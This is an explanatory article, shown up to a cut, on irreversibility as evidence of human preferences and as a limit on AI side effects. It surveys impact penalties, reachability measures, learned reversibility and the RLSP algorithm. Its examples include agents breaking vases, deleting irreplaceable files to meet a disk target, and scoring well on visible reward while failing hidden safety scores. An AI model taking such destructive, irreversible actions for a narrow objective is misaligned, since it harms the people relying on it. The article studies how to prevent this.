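# Irreversible Change as Evidence of What People Want, and as a Limit on AI Side Effects

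## Why irreversible changes might reveal what people want

An irreversible change is one after which nobody can restore the earlier state, or one that people accept as equivalent. Smashing a vase is irreversible, unlike moving it to another shelf. AI safety researchers study this difference because an AI system's instructions usually leave out most of what people care about, and the system has to fill in the rest. Irreversibility can serve as evidence about what people want, and as a reason for caution when the system does not know what they want.

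In the standard example, as described in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), a robot must get from point A to point B as quickly as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The person who set the task wants the vase to stay whole but never said so, and a robot rewarded only for speed will walk into the vase and break it. In the paper's second example, the robot must make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. This is also irreversible, but a sensible designer wants the robot to do it.

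### Why designers cannot list everything to leave alone

A designer can penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that this approach covers only the harms the designer thinks of in advance. A robot that carries a box across a room might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to find and penalise every such disruption. Researchers use the term "side effect" for a change that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues trace the problem to objectives that reward only one aspect of a large environment. Such an objective implies indifference to everything else, so the robot may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

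Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already tried to make lists workable. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to bring disk use below 90 per cent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup. They proposed two kinds of instruction. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never violate, even under a direct order. A "restore" constraint names a condition that the agent should restore when it finishes, unless this conflicts with the order. For example, the agent should recompress files it had to open. The planning program checks each action it considers against every constraint. The check is fast, but somebody still has to write the constraints, and the agent can still do whatever the list omits.

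Later researchers doubted that such lists could be made long enough. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, called the approach labour-intensive and brittle. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, observed that the list has to grow as a system becomes more powerful, because the system can affect more of the world. A clause against killing people needs others against imprisoning them or making them unhappy, and so on. Side effects also arise when the goal is fine but the designers lack knowledge. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house.

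This difficulty resembles an older one in logic-based AI, the frame problem, which dates from 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a program that has two rules: painting an object changes its colour, and moving an object changes its position. The program paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden. It does not follow logically that the object is still blue, because neither rule excludes a colour change during the move. The programmer has to add a statement for each property that each action leaves unchanged. With M actions and N properties, that is almost M × N statements, so 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need nearly 100,000. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) compare the frame problem of specifying everything an action does not change with the side effects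 problem of specifying everything it should not change.

Logicians have more or less solved the technical frame problem with a default rule, which is to assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless evidence suggests otherwise. The matching rule for side effects would be to leave everything unchanged unless the task requires otherwise. No agent could follow this rule literally. Armstrong and Levinstein note that any action or inaction changes the world subtly but irreversibly, down to the arrangement of its particles. At that level of detail, a robot that walks round the vase has altered the world as permanently as one that breaks it. Counting only large physical changes does not help either. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. That would displace far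 more mass than killing every human being. They conclude that a useful measure of impact depends on which changes people care about, so the designer cannot entirely avoid the question of preferences.

### The model behind the examples

Most of the technical work uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the whole situation at one moment, such as where the robot is and whether the vase is intact. In every state the agent picks an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A discount factor, written γ and usually set between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward of 1 that arrives after t steps adds γ^t to the total, so with γ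 = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away adds about 0.35. Krakovna and colleagues also assume a "do nothing" action, or noop, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A designer can use it to ask what would have happened without the agent.

Under the scoring that Leike and colleagues use in their test environments, saving even a couple of steps is enough to make breaking the vase the higher-scoring choice. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point at every step, with no discounting. If the path through the vase takes six steps and the way round takes eight, the totals are 44 and 42, so the agent gains two points by breaking the vase.

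Reachability is how reliably and how quickly an agent that acts optimally can get from one state to another. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach states with an intact vase and states with a broken one. Once the vase breaks, the reachability of every state with an intact vase drops to zero. An absorbing state is one that a system can never leave. If we consider only the vase, with the two states "whole" and "broken", then "broken" is an absorbing state. The room as a whole has not entered an absorbing state, because the robot can still move among the states with a broken vase.

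One of the environments that Leike and colleagues built tests for this kind of loss. A box blocks the agent's way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. A performance score hidden from the agent deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall. The researchers ran two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on a set of such environments. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score, as the researchers had expected, since neither agent has a mechanism for avoiding harms that its reward leaves out.

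### Two separate reasons to spare the vase

A robot might walk around a vase because it has inferred that people want the vase whole, or because it does not know what they want and breaking the vase is permanent. Writers often do not separate these two reasons. Amodei and colleagues, for example, expect side effects to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. They use this claim about what the state of the world reveals to support advice about acting under uncertainty, suggesting that an agent unsure of its reward function should avoid large effects.

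If people have long avoided an irreversible change, they probably care about avoiding it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a householder, Alice, who asks a robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in its path. The robot finds the vase unbroken in a room where Alice has been moving about. Because relatively few ways of behaving in that room would have left the vase intact, the robot infers that Alice took care not to break it. The paper's algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), computes this inference.

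The argument depends largely on irreversibility. A broken vase can't be mended, so an intact one must have survived every day since it arrived. A cushion in its proper place shows at most that somebody straightened it recently. Alice's room looks the same whether or not she has walked on the carpet, so the robot learns very little about whether she likes walking on it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a broader version of the argument. They give three reasons why the way the world would go if nobody deployed an AI agent carries information about human preferences: people have already improved the world to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and evolution has fitted their preferences to the conditions they live in. Their example of the third reason is oxygen. Humans did not choose the amount of oxygen in the air, but they evolved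 on a planet that had it. An agent could therefore be right to leave the oxygen alone even though people have no history of taking care not to remove it. The evolutionary reason makes the present state informative about more things, but this additional information does not come from anyone's choices.

The precautionary claim is that if an agent does not know what people want, a permanent mistake is worse than a correctable one. This claim does not depend on observing Alice. If the robot spares a vase that nobody values, it has only taken a short detour, and Alice can still throw the vase away tomorrow, but if it breaks a vase she values, neither of them can correct the mistake. Krakovna and colleagues describe the harm in terms of later tasks, since Alice may next want the robot to put flowers in the vase. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) extends the point to software. A user can notice and discard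 a chatbot's wrong statement, but the same error by an agent with access to tools can cause a change that nobody can recover from.

The precautionary claim can hold where the evidential claim doesn't help. In one version of Shah and colleagues' room, the vase stands well away from Alice's route to her goal, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it. RLSP, which was given her starting position, therefore gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. An agent with a penalty for lost reachability went around it, because the penalty does not depend on where Alice had walked.

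The reverse can happen too. Suppose Alice has spent ten years stepping around a one-of-a-kind vase, and last week the potter began selling identical copies that she considers just as good. Her ten years of care are still strong evidence that she wants an intact vase in the room. But she could now replace a broken vase, so most of the case for special caution is gone. The evidence depends on whether the change was irreversible when people had the chance to make it, while the case for caution depends on whether it is irreversible from now on.

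### Irreversible changes that people make on purpose

Neither claim justifies treating "irreversible" as another word for "unwanted". People eat food, burn fuel and cut cloth, and sometimes they want the change to be permanent, as when they shred old bank statements. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, however large the reward. A bonus for staying able to return to the starting state is more flexible, but if the task requires breaking an egg, the agent loses that ability anyway. Breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire then earn the same bonus, as their later paper points out, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to prevent the fire.

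Eggs are also a problem for the claim that people's leaving something unbroken is evidence that they want it unbroken. The eggs in a family's fridge are intact, breaking them is irreversible, and the family has been in the kitchen every day. A robot that reasoned about the eggs as it did about the vase would conclude that the family likes to keep eggs whole. To avoid that conclusion, it also has to consider what people have used up.

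Shah and colleagues tested a case of this kind with a toy train that stops unless someone gives it a new battery every ten steps. There were two batteries at the start and no way to get more. When the robot arrived, one battery had been used and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that Alice wants the train to run, and the robot delivered the remaining battery. Agents with penalties for change or for lost reachability counted using a battery as a side effect, and they failed when the stated reward covered only reaching the door. But RLSP also inferred that Alice does not want batteries, because the room would have looked almost the same whether she disliked batteries or wanted the train to run. So a used-up object shows that somebody was willing to give it up, but it may not show why.

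### From safe exploration to preference inference

Reversibility first became a topic in reinforcement learning because robots that learn by trial and error can wreck themselves. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that most exploration algorithms assumed an ergodic environment, in which an agent can get from any state to any other, so "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash or a skier who can enter a valley with no lift. Their method allows only policies under which the agent, if recalled partway through, could return to its home state with a probability that the user sets. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, so they substituted a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. The method was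 designed to keep the machine able to return home and did not try to infer what people want.

A separate discussion had begun on blogs about how to limit very powerful systems. Stuart Armstrong's post *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, from 2013, refers back to ideas for "reduced impact AI" from about a year earlier. Armstrong and Levinstein later gave the approach a general form:

U = u − μR

Here u rewards the task, R measures how far the world differs from one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, and μ sets the weight of that penalty. Unlike a ban, a penalty allows side effects when the reward is large enough. With a suitable μ, the robot will break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward exceeds the penalty, but it won't walk through the vase to save a few steps.

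In 2016, Amodei and colleagues presented impact penalties to a wider machine learning audience and warned that if the penalty is simply the distance from the starting state, the agent will also resist changes caused by nature or other people. Leike and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a penalty could discourage irreversible actions specifically. A year later, Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many states an action makes unreachable, not only whether the agent can go back. Shah and colleagues objected in 2019 that such penalties apply to every irreversible effect, including the ones people want, and proposed inferring people's preferences instead.

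Both lines of work predate today's language-model agents, which delete files, send messages and change access rights. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the question of reversibility from the early penalties to these agents. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives draft ratings of 536 software tools, based on whether anyone could undo their effects.

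## Deciding what counts as undoing a change

Suppose a robot moves a vase to another shelf and later puts it back. Most people would say the robot has undone the move, even though the vase now stands a fraction of a millimetre from its old position, its base has left a faint scratch on the shelf, and the robot has used some electricity. Every action leaves traces like these, so anyone who calls a change reversible has to decide which differences to ignore.

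Engineers who build robots to undo changes have to decide what counts as undone. In *Inverse Manipulation through Symbolic Planning and Residual Operator Learning*, Yildirim, Rauso and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated robot arm to undo a push. The arm slides a cube across a table without gripping it, so running the motion backwards would leave the cube where it is. They therefore defined "undone" by four conditions: the cube is back at its starting place, it is no longer at the goal, the gripper is open, and the gripper is near the cube. A planner picks the cube up and sets it down about 17 millimetres from its starting place, and a learned policy then corrects the position. The cube ended within the permitted one centimetre in nine of ten test runs, compared with one in ten for the planner alone. If the researchers had allowed five centimetres, the planner alone would very likely have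 been enough. A new scratch on the cube would not matter at any tolerance, because the four conditions don't cover scratches.

### The bucket of water

People can easily agree on what matters about a cube on a table, but Stuart Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a case where they might not. A robot has to reach a destination and can get there by wading through a shallow pool. In front of the pool stands a bucket of water with slightly different salts in it. The fastest route is to run straight through, kicking the bucket into the pool on the way. Armstrong asks whether the robot could reverse this.

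If the bucket holds ordinary water, the robot can refill it from the pool. If somebody balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, restoring the contents is possible but takes a lot of difficult work. If the water is from the last bath a woman's husband took before he died, she cares about that particular water, and no one can collect its molecules again. The kick could be physically identical in all three cases, so a robot that looks only at the physics cannot tell them apart.

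Armstrong rejects a rule that the robot always go around the bucket. Almost any action does irreparable harm according to some conceivable set of preferences, so an agent that avoided all such actions could not act at all. The robot has to be able to kick the bucket when doing so is useful and nobody minds about the contents, and both conditions depend on what people value. Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility or low impact requires some portion of human preferences.

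In the discussion below the post, he adds that the robot needs to know only part of people's values, because people with very different values can agree about what counts as low impact. For example, two neighbours might disagree about whether old bath water is worth keeping, but both would call flooding the street a large change.

### Attempts to do without preferences

Alex Turner, who works on measuring impact through attainable utility (how well an agent could still do on various goals), replied to Armstrong that the thought experiment starts from the wrong question. In Turner's view, an impact measure is meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power, so that people can still get the agent to do what they want. Turner therefore thought that such a measure has little to do with literal reversibility, and that nobody needs to decide whether molecules count. Turner also expected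 the robot to walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change how well the robot could do on most goals, and saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone.

Armstrong granted that leaving the bucket alone is harmless in this set-up, but repeated that some tasks require the equivalent of kicking it. In the same discussion, Victoria Krakovna restated the objection that a measure with no information about preferences cannot distinguish a bucket that matters to someone from one that doesn't. Turner called this a cogent summary and said there was a deeper disagreement about what needs doing. I expect Turner's approach to work well against an agent that seizes a power grid, since that leaves people less able to pursue nearly any goal. I expect it to work less well for the widow, who permanently loses something but keeps almost all her power to get what she wants.

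Krakovna offered two ways for an impact measure to distinguish the cases. The first is to adjust μ, the weight on the whole penalty. If the robot is going to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designer sets a low weight, and the robot kicks the bucket. This accounts for the urgency of the task, but no value of μ makes the robot spill the plain water and spare the bath water. Suppose the detour loses the robot 2 points and the measure gives kicking either bucket an impact of 1. With μ = 1 the robot kicks both buckets, and with μ = 3 it kicks neither.

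Her other suggestion, to give some states more weight than others, does separate them. Losing "the bath water is in the bucket" would then count for more than losing "plain water is in the bucket". But the weights would then contain information about preferences. Krakovna accepted this, and suggested that an agent might infer them from the state it finds the world in. Armstrong replied that he and Krakovna fully agreed.

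Michael Cohen tried to get the right answer by measuring how much a change sets back a broad sample of goals. Under most goals, he argued, a bucket refilled with the same salt mixture is about as good as the original, even though the atoms differ. Spilling the water therefore sets those goals back by roughly the effort of remaking the mixture, and it affects fewer goals if the mixture has few uses. This gives sensible results for the plain water and the industrial water without asking anyone what they want. It does badly on the bath water, which is useful for almost nothing, so losing it would set back hardly any of the goals in the sample. As a compromise, Cohen also proposed looking for the features of the world that people seem to be optimising and penalising irreversible changes only in those.

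Donald Hobson proposed looking at consequences. If the water is going into a nuclear reactor that will explode unless the salts are right, a tiny difference in the bucket leads to an enormous difference later. Hobson would compare the world after the robot has acted and tried to reverse its action with the world in which it did nothing, using only quantities that are useful for predicting the future. He also suggested a simpler rule, that a change matters more when it affects more energy. Armstrong answered that human ideas of "similar enough" do not follow physical ones. Somebody who just needs some liquid would accept purple-tinted alcohol in the bucket, while the widow would accept no substitute. The energy rule can also give great weight to harmless changes, since the slow shift in planetary orbits that Naiff and Goel imagined involves a vast amount of energy and harms nobody.

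By 2021 Krakovna had mostly come to agree with Armstrong's conclusion. On AXRP, an AI safety research podcast, she said that an impact measure that is both useful and independent of human values is probably impossible, and credited Rohin Shah with making the point. She was not sure she liked the bucket example, and she did not think the conclusion mattered much, because designers can put preferences into the measure by choosing how it represents the world or how it weights different options. She was less certain that this would be easier than learning human values in general. One possible advantage is that a separate low-impact term would make the agent's reward easier for people to interpret.

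Armstrong's conclusion seems right, but it creates a problem for using irreversibility as evidence of what people want. A robot that infers Alice's wishes from an intact vase has already assumed that "whole" and "broken" are different states, and that the arrangement of dust on the vase does not matter. It needs some knowledge of what people care about before it can learn what they prefer. The reasoning isn't circular, because knowing that people distinguish whole vases from broken ones does not tell the robot which they prefer, and Alice's behaviour can still show that. The danger is that the designer will leave out a feature people care about. If the robot's description of the room records only the volume of water in each bucket, no amount of evidence about the widow's care will lead it to the right conclusion.

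### How hard is it to go back?

Even when people agree on which state to restore, some states are harder to restore than others. Replacing a factory-made vase takes £15 and a trip to the shop. A restorer might mend a broken antique for £400 in six weeks, with some chance of failure. Nobody can replace the only surviving vase by a dead potter. Under a yes-or-no test of reversibility, the antique has to go in the same class as one of the other two vases, and either choice gives the robot bad guidance about how carefully to walk past it.

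The simplest graded measure uses delay. As Krakovna explained on AXRP, an agent can score a state by γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, raised to the number of steps needed to reach that state. After a vase breaks, the state in which it is intact scores less the longer the vase takes to restore, and scores 0 if nobody can ever restore it. A robot that breaks a vase and mends it therefore does worse than one that walks around it. Averaging over possible outcomes can also account for the risk that a repair fails, but the money a repair costs has to be included separately.

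*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) measures how much it costs to undo an action. In its example, an agent shops online for a user, and each action costs 1, except that returning a delivered item costs 10. Adding an item to the cart costs 1 to undo. Undoing an order that has not shipped costs 3, because the agent has to cancel it, search for the item again and put it back in the cart. If the order has shipped, the agent has to return the item instead of canceling the order, so undoing it costs 12. The paper uses the higher figure because the agent cannot choose whether the order ships first.

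The figure of 12 applies only if the recovery goes smoothly. The item may sell out before the agent gets it into the cart, and the agent then has to search again, possibly many times. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak budget, the smallest with which recovery can succeed, from a strong budget, which is enough even in the worst case. Placing the order has a weak budget of 12 and no finite strong budget. Breaking the antique vase is more serious. If the restorer's attempt can reduce the pieces to powder, the weak budget is £400, but no amount of money guarantees getting the vase back. An agent that considered only the weak budget would take too little care to avoid breaking it.

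These figures still depend on what counts as the same state. The shopping model records only how far the purchase has got, so it counts the order as undone once the item is back in the cart and leaves out the fuel the delivery van burned. Waghmare and Sufi sort software actions into four classes, from exact restoration to irreversible effects, instead of giving each action a figure.

A change can also be only partly reversible. In the box-pushing test described earlier, the agent ends up on the other side of the box whichever way it pushes, so it can never return to the exact starting state. A measure that checks only whether the agent can return to that state rates both pushes as equally bad. Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that a box in a corner is stuck for good, while a box beside a wall loses only some of its freedom to move, a difference that relative reachability takes into account.

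### Learning reversibility from experience

The shopping example has only a few states, and its designers could write down the cost of every action. Nobody can do this for a household or an office, so researchers have looked for ways for an agent to learn what it can undo.

An agent can learn which changes it can undo by practising. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained a forward policy that attempts the task together with a reset policy that tries to return to a starting state. Before each action, the agent checks the reset policy's estimate of how well a reset would go afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the estimated probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the agent cancels the action and switches to the reset policy.

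In a small grid with some cells that the agent could not leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 meant that a person would have had to intervene 78 per cent less often, and the agent did not need more steps to solve the task. In one of five simulated control tasks, an arm pushed a puck and could knock it out of reach. It needed half as many manual resets as a standard agent and eventually earned the same reward. In another, a running robot that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as the standard agent and earned a higher reward.

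The agent learns to avoid a danger only after it has met that danger or a similar one, so this does little to protect a one-of-a-kind vase. Eysenbach and colleagues also note that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. They also had to define a successful reset themselves. For the running robot, the reset reward depended mainly on whether the robot was upright and close to where it began. A real robot would also have to judge from noisy sensors whether two states were the same.

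Another approach needs no practice at resetting. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a neural network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. Training maximises the average of

h(next state) − h(current state)

and a second term keeps the numbers from growing without limit. If an agent moves back and forth between two places equally often, a rise in one direction cancels a fall in the other, so h ends up the same for both. If vases break and never mend, h can rise with every breakage. The researchers propose subtracting an amount proportional to each rise in h from the agent's reward, which discourages irreversible steps.

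They tested this in a 7 × 7 grid where an agent moved at random and destroyed any vase it walked into. h jumped by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke and otherwise stayed level, so the network had in effect learned to count broken vases. In Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall. Random noise in the observations did little harm. But when they added a clock, h began to follow it, because a clock also changes in only one direction.

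The result depends on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. A network trained only on observations of a kintsugi master might learn that time runs from broken vases to whole ones. They therefore use an agent that acts at random, since random actions are very unlikely to mend a vase. But this can make a change look irreversible when a skilled agent might easily undo it. Random actions will mix up a sorted pack of cards and almost never sort it again, so h would rise as the cards got mixed up, although a person could put them back in order in a few minutes.

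It also needs some process that runs in one direction. In a simulation of a car in a valley, h carried useful information with friction and almost none without it. This is because a frictionless car rolls up and down forever, and a recording of it looks much the same played backwards.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, do refer to a skilled agent in their definition. They define an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the state the agent left. Computing this would require finding the best way back from every action, so they instead use a network that takes two observations from the same recording and predicts which came first. If one always precedes the other, as a whole vase precedes a broken one, an irreversible change probably lies between them. The agent can probably move freely between two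 observations that are equally likely to occur in either order. The agent can then reject any action whose score from the network passes a chosen threshold.

The tests included balancing a pole on a cart, crossing a lawn that footsteps spoil, and Sokoban. In the simpler worlds, Grinsztajn and colleagues' agents never failed and caused no side effects, even without access to the reward function. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) used a learned classifier of reversibility to decide when a robot is stuck and should call a person.

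The substitute can go wrong when the recordings cover too little. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, point out that an agent with fixed habits may seldom revisit a state, so the network can label a reversible step as irreversible, or an irreversible step as reversible. If the agent in the recordings always walks from left to right, walking right will look as irreversible as breaking a vase. They also object to using one threshold for every situation. For each action in each state, their method keeps a running estimate of how often the agent returns to that state within K steps, and it reduces the reward when the estimate is low. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the method rolls the agent back to its previous state.

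In a grid world with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent and raised the average return by 55 per cent. In a simulated taxi task, it removed at least 99.9 per cent of illegal actions. But the paper's comparisons show that most of the benefit came from the rollback, which is available only where something can restore the previous state on demand. Simulators and some software can do that, but a robot that has walked off a real cliff cannot. The method also counts a return only if the agent re-enters exactly the same state. Every action would look irreversible with camera images, because no two match perfectly.

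*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) presents CoLaP, a planner that works directly from images. It learns to estimate how many steps it takes to get from one image to another, and the estimate can differ by direction. Falling through ice takes one step, but no recorded episode shows an agent climbing out, so training raises the estimate for the return journey without anyone having to label the fall as a failure. The planner then samples several possible futures for each plan and averages the time to the goal. In one example, the direct route across the ice takes 10 steps, but half the time the agent falls through and loses the whole 50-step episode. The average is 30 steps, so a safe 20-step detour is better.

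On four tasks where the main difficulty was an irreversible hazard, the planner succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time when it used this estimate, compared with 61.1 per cent when the researchers forced the estimate to be the same in both directions. This is good evidence that an agent can learn about one-way changes from recordings alone. However, the method relies on the assumption that what never happens in the recordings cannot happen. The planner would probably treat breaking a mendable vase as irreversible, like ending up under the ice, unless one of the episodes showed a repair.

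CoLaP had the highest average success rate across all nine tasks, 66.8 per cent, but it did poorly when a robot had to handle objects. In one task, an arm had to carry a cube past a hole in the table, and CoLaP succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts. Chowdhury and colleagues attribute this to the underlying model's representation of images, which hardly changes when the cube moves because the arm fills most of the picture. The planner therefore treats a scene with the cube in the wrong place as nearly the same state as the goal, so it drops the cube and matches only the position of the arm.

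## Inferring preferences from what people have left intact

A robot that finds an intact vase in a busy room has some reason to think that the people there look after it. The strength of this evidence depends on how easily they could have broken the vase, how long it has stood there, and whether anyone could have mended it. The calculation below illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose a careful person has a 1 per cent chance of breaking the vase at each step of time, and an indifferent person has a 10 per cent chance. Nobody can mend it. After T steps, the vase is still whole with probability 0.99^T if the person is careful and 0.90^T if the person is indifferent. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

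(0.99 / 0.90)^T = 1.1^T

An intact vase therefore favours "careful" by 6.7 to 1 after 20 steps and 117 to 1 after 50. A robot that initially thought one person in ten was careful would put the probability that this person is careful at 43 per cent after 20 steps and 93 per cent after 50.

A vase that breaks at the first step favours "indifferent" by 10 to 1. After 20 steps the ratio falls to 4.8 to 1, and after 500 steps a broken vase is almost no evidence of indifference, because by then nearly everyone would have broken it, careful or not.

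Suppose the same two people knock a cushion off the sofa with the same chances as before, but each has a 10 per cent chance per step of putting it back. After a while, the cushion is in place 91 per cent of the time in the careful person's home and 50 per cent of the time in the indifferent person's. Finding it in place favours "careful" by about 1.8 to 1, and waiting longer does not raise that ratio.

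| Steps | Whole vase, odds for "careful" | Broken vase, odds for "indifferent" | Cushion in place, odds for "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 117 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 500 | over 10^20 | 1.01 | 1.8 |

So when something that people could easily and permanently lose has survived, its survival is strong evidence that they care about it, while its loss is often weak evidence that they don't. With the cushion, the robot learns more from finding it on the floor, which in the long run favours "indifferent" by 5.5 to 1, than from finding it in place. To learn as much from the cushion as from a single look at the intact vase, the robot would have to keep coming back. Ten visits, far enough apart to be independent and with the cushion in place every time, would give odds of nearly 400 to 1 that people care.

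These figures depend on the gap between the two people's chances of breaking the vase. If an indifferent person had only a 2 per cent chance of breaking it at each step, 50 steps would give a ratio of 1.7 to 1. If the vase stood behind thick glass, neither person could break it and the ratio would stay at 1 to 1. A robot should not accept the figure for 500 steps, because long before then it should suspect that the vase is tougher than it assumed or that nobody walks past it.

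Things that nobody can affect, like the vase behind glass, stay as they are whatever people want. Rohin Shah, who led the work on Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), has used the example of quasars. The atmosphere is a harder case, because people do affect it. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP would miss people's preference for oxygen. A robot might even conclude from rising carbon dioxide that people want more of it.

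### How RLSP works

In a real room, the robot doesn't know the chances of 1 and 10 per cent, and it must consider many objects at once. RLSP derives such chances from a model of how Alice chooses her actions.

The designer first describes every state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at a particular door. Alice's reward for a state s is

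r(s) = θ · f(s)

where f(s) lists the values of the features and θ gives a weight for each one. A weight of −1 on broken vases means that she loses one unit of reward per broken vase at every step. The robot also knows how the world works, including that walking into a vase breaks it and that nothing mends it. What it has to find is θ.

The method depends heavily on knowing how the world changes without human action. Shah has described a robot that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but does not know that dust settles by itself. When it finds a dusty vase, it infers that Alice wants it dusty. Preserving whatever is common would not solve the problem either. Most cliffs have no warning signs, and a robot that took this for a preference might stop people from putting signs up.

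RLSP assumes that Alice is noisily rational, which means that she makes mistakes but makes expensive ones less often than cheap ones. In state s she takes action a with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a and then keeps acting in the same noisy way, and V(s) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions are equally good, she takes each half the time. If one is better by 1 unit, she takes it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by 5 units, she takes it 99.3 per cent of the time.

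This model treats mistakes as random, but people also make systematic ones, for instance when they have not yet learned which objects are fragile. RLSP would probably infer from a newcomer's early breakages that the person does not care about breaking things. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies this harder problem, in which a predictor must work out the reward someone is pursuing from their behaviour alone, while they are still learning.

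Since the robot did not see what Alice did, it considers every history of T steps that could have ended in the room as it now is. To get the probability of one history, it multiplies the probability of the starting state by the probability of each action and each result. Adding up all the histories that end in the observed state s₀ gives

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(history | θ)

To see the effect of the sum, suppose Alice has crossed the room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one of which would break the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she picks each route half the time, and the vase has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten crossings. If going round it is worth 5 units more to her than going through it, that chance is about 93.5 per cent. An intact vase is therefore more than 900 times as probable if she cares this much.

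RLSP then searches for the weights θ that make the observed room most probable. It starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. At each step, it compares two sets of feature counts. The first is averaged over the histories that fit the room, in proportion to each history's probability under the current guess. The second is what Alice would produce on average, from the same starting points, if the current guess were right. RLSP changes θ in the direction of the difference between them, with a correction for luck when actions have uncertain results.

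Suppose the current guess gives broken vases a weight of zero. If Alice had this weight, she would often break the vase, but no history that ends with an intact vase contains a broken one. Subtracting the broken vases expected under the current guess from those in the histories that fit the intact vase gives a negative number, so RLSP lowers the weight. A prior that favours weights near zero keeps the weight from falling without limit.

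RLSP uses dynamic programming, which moves through time one step at a time and keeps running totals for each state, because there are too many histories to list one by one. With five possible actions, there are about 95 trillion sequences of 20 actions. Dynamic programming works here only if a computer can list all the states.

Shah and colleagues also tried an algorithm that samples many plausible values of θ instead of finding the single best one. It was slower and noisier, and they did not pursue it. But it would show the robot which weights are still uncertain, so the robot could act cautiously or ask Alice.

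### Combining the inferred reward with the instructions

The robot now has one reward that Alice stated and another that it inferred. RLSP adds them together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_spec

where λ sets how much her instructions count. The two rewards usually conflict. RLSP infers θ_Alice on the assumption that she was working towards the room as it is, so the inferred reward tends to be highest when nothing changes. But Alice gives a robot instructions because she wants something to change. If λ is too small, the robot may just stand still, and if it is too large, the robot will break the vase. The researchers tuned λ for their tests, which a household robot could not do without knowing the right answer in advance.

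They also tried using the stated reward as the starting guess about what Alice wants, then revising it with the evidence from the room. This assumes that what Alice asks of the robot resembles what she was doing herself, but she often asks for something because she was not doing it. The two methods performed about equally well, though simple addition was slightly more robust.

A more promising idea, which Shah and colleagues leave for later work, is to split the inferred reward in two. The robot would discard the part that describes Alice's own task, such as going to the black door, and keep the part that describes the conditions she respected along the way, such as leaving vases whole. If several people had used the room for different tasks, these conditions would be what their rewards had in common.

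### The test rooms

The researchers built a set of small grid worlds, each with a stated reward that leaves out something Alice cares about. They compared RLSP with three alternatives: following only the stated reward, penalising any change in the features, and relative reachability, which penalises lost options. At first they gave RLSP Alice's starting point.

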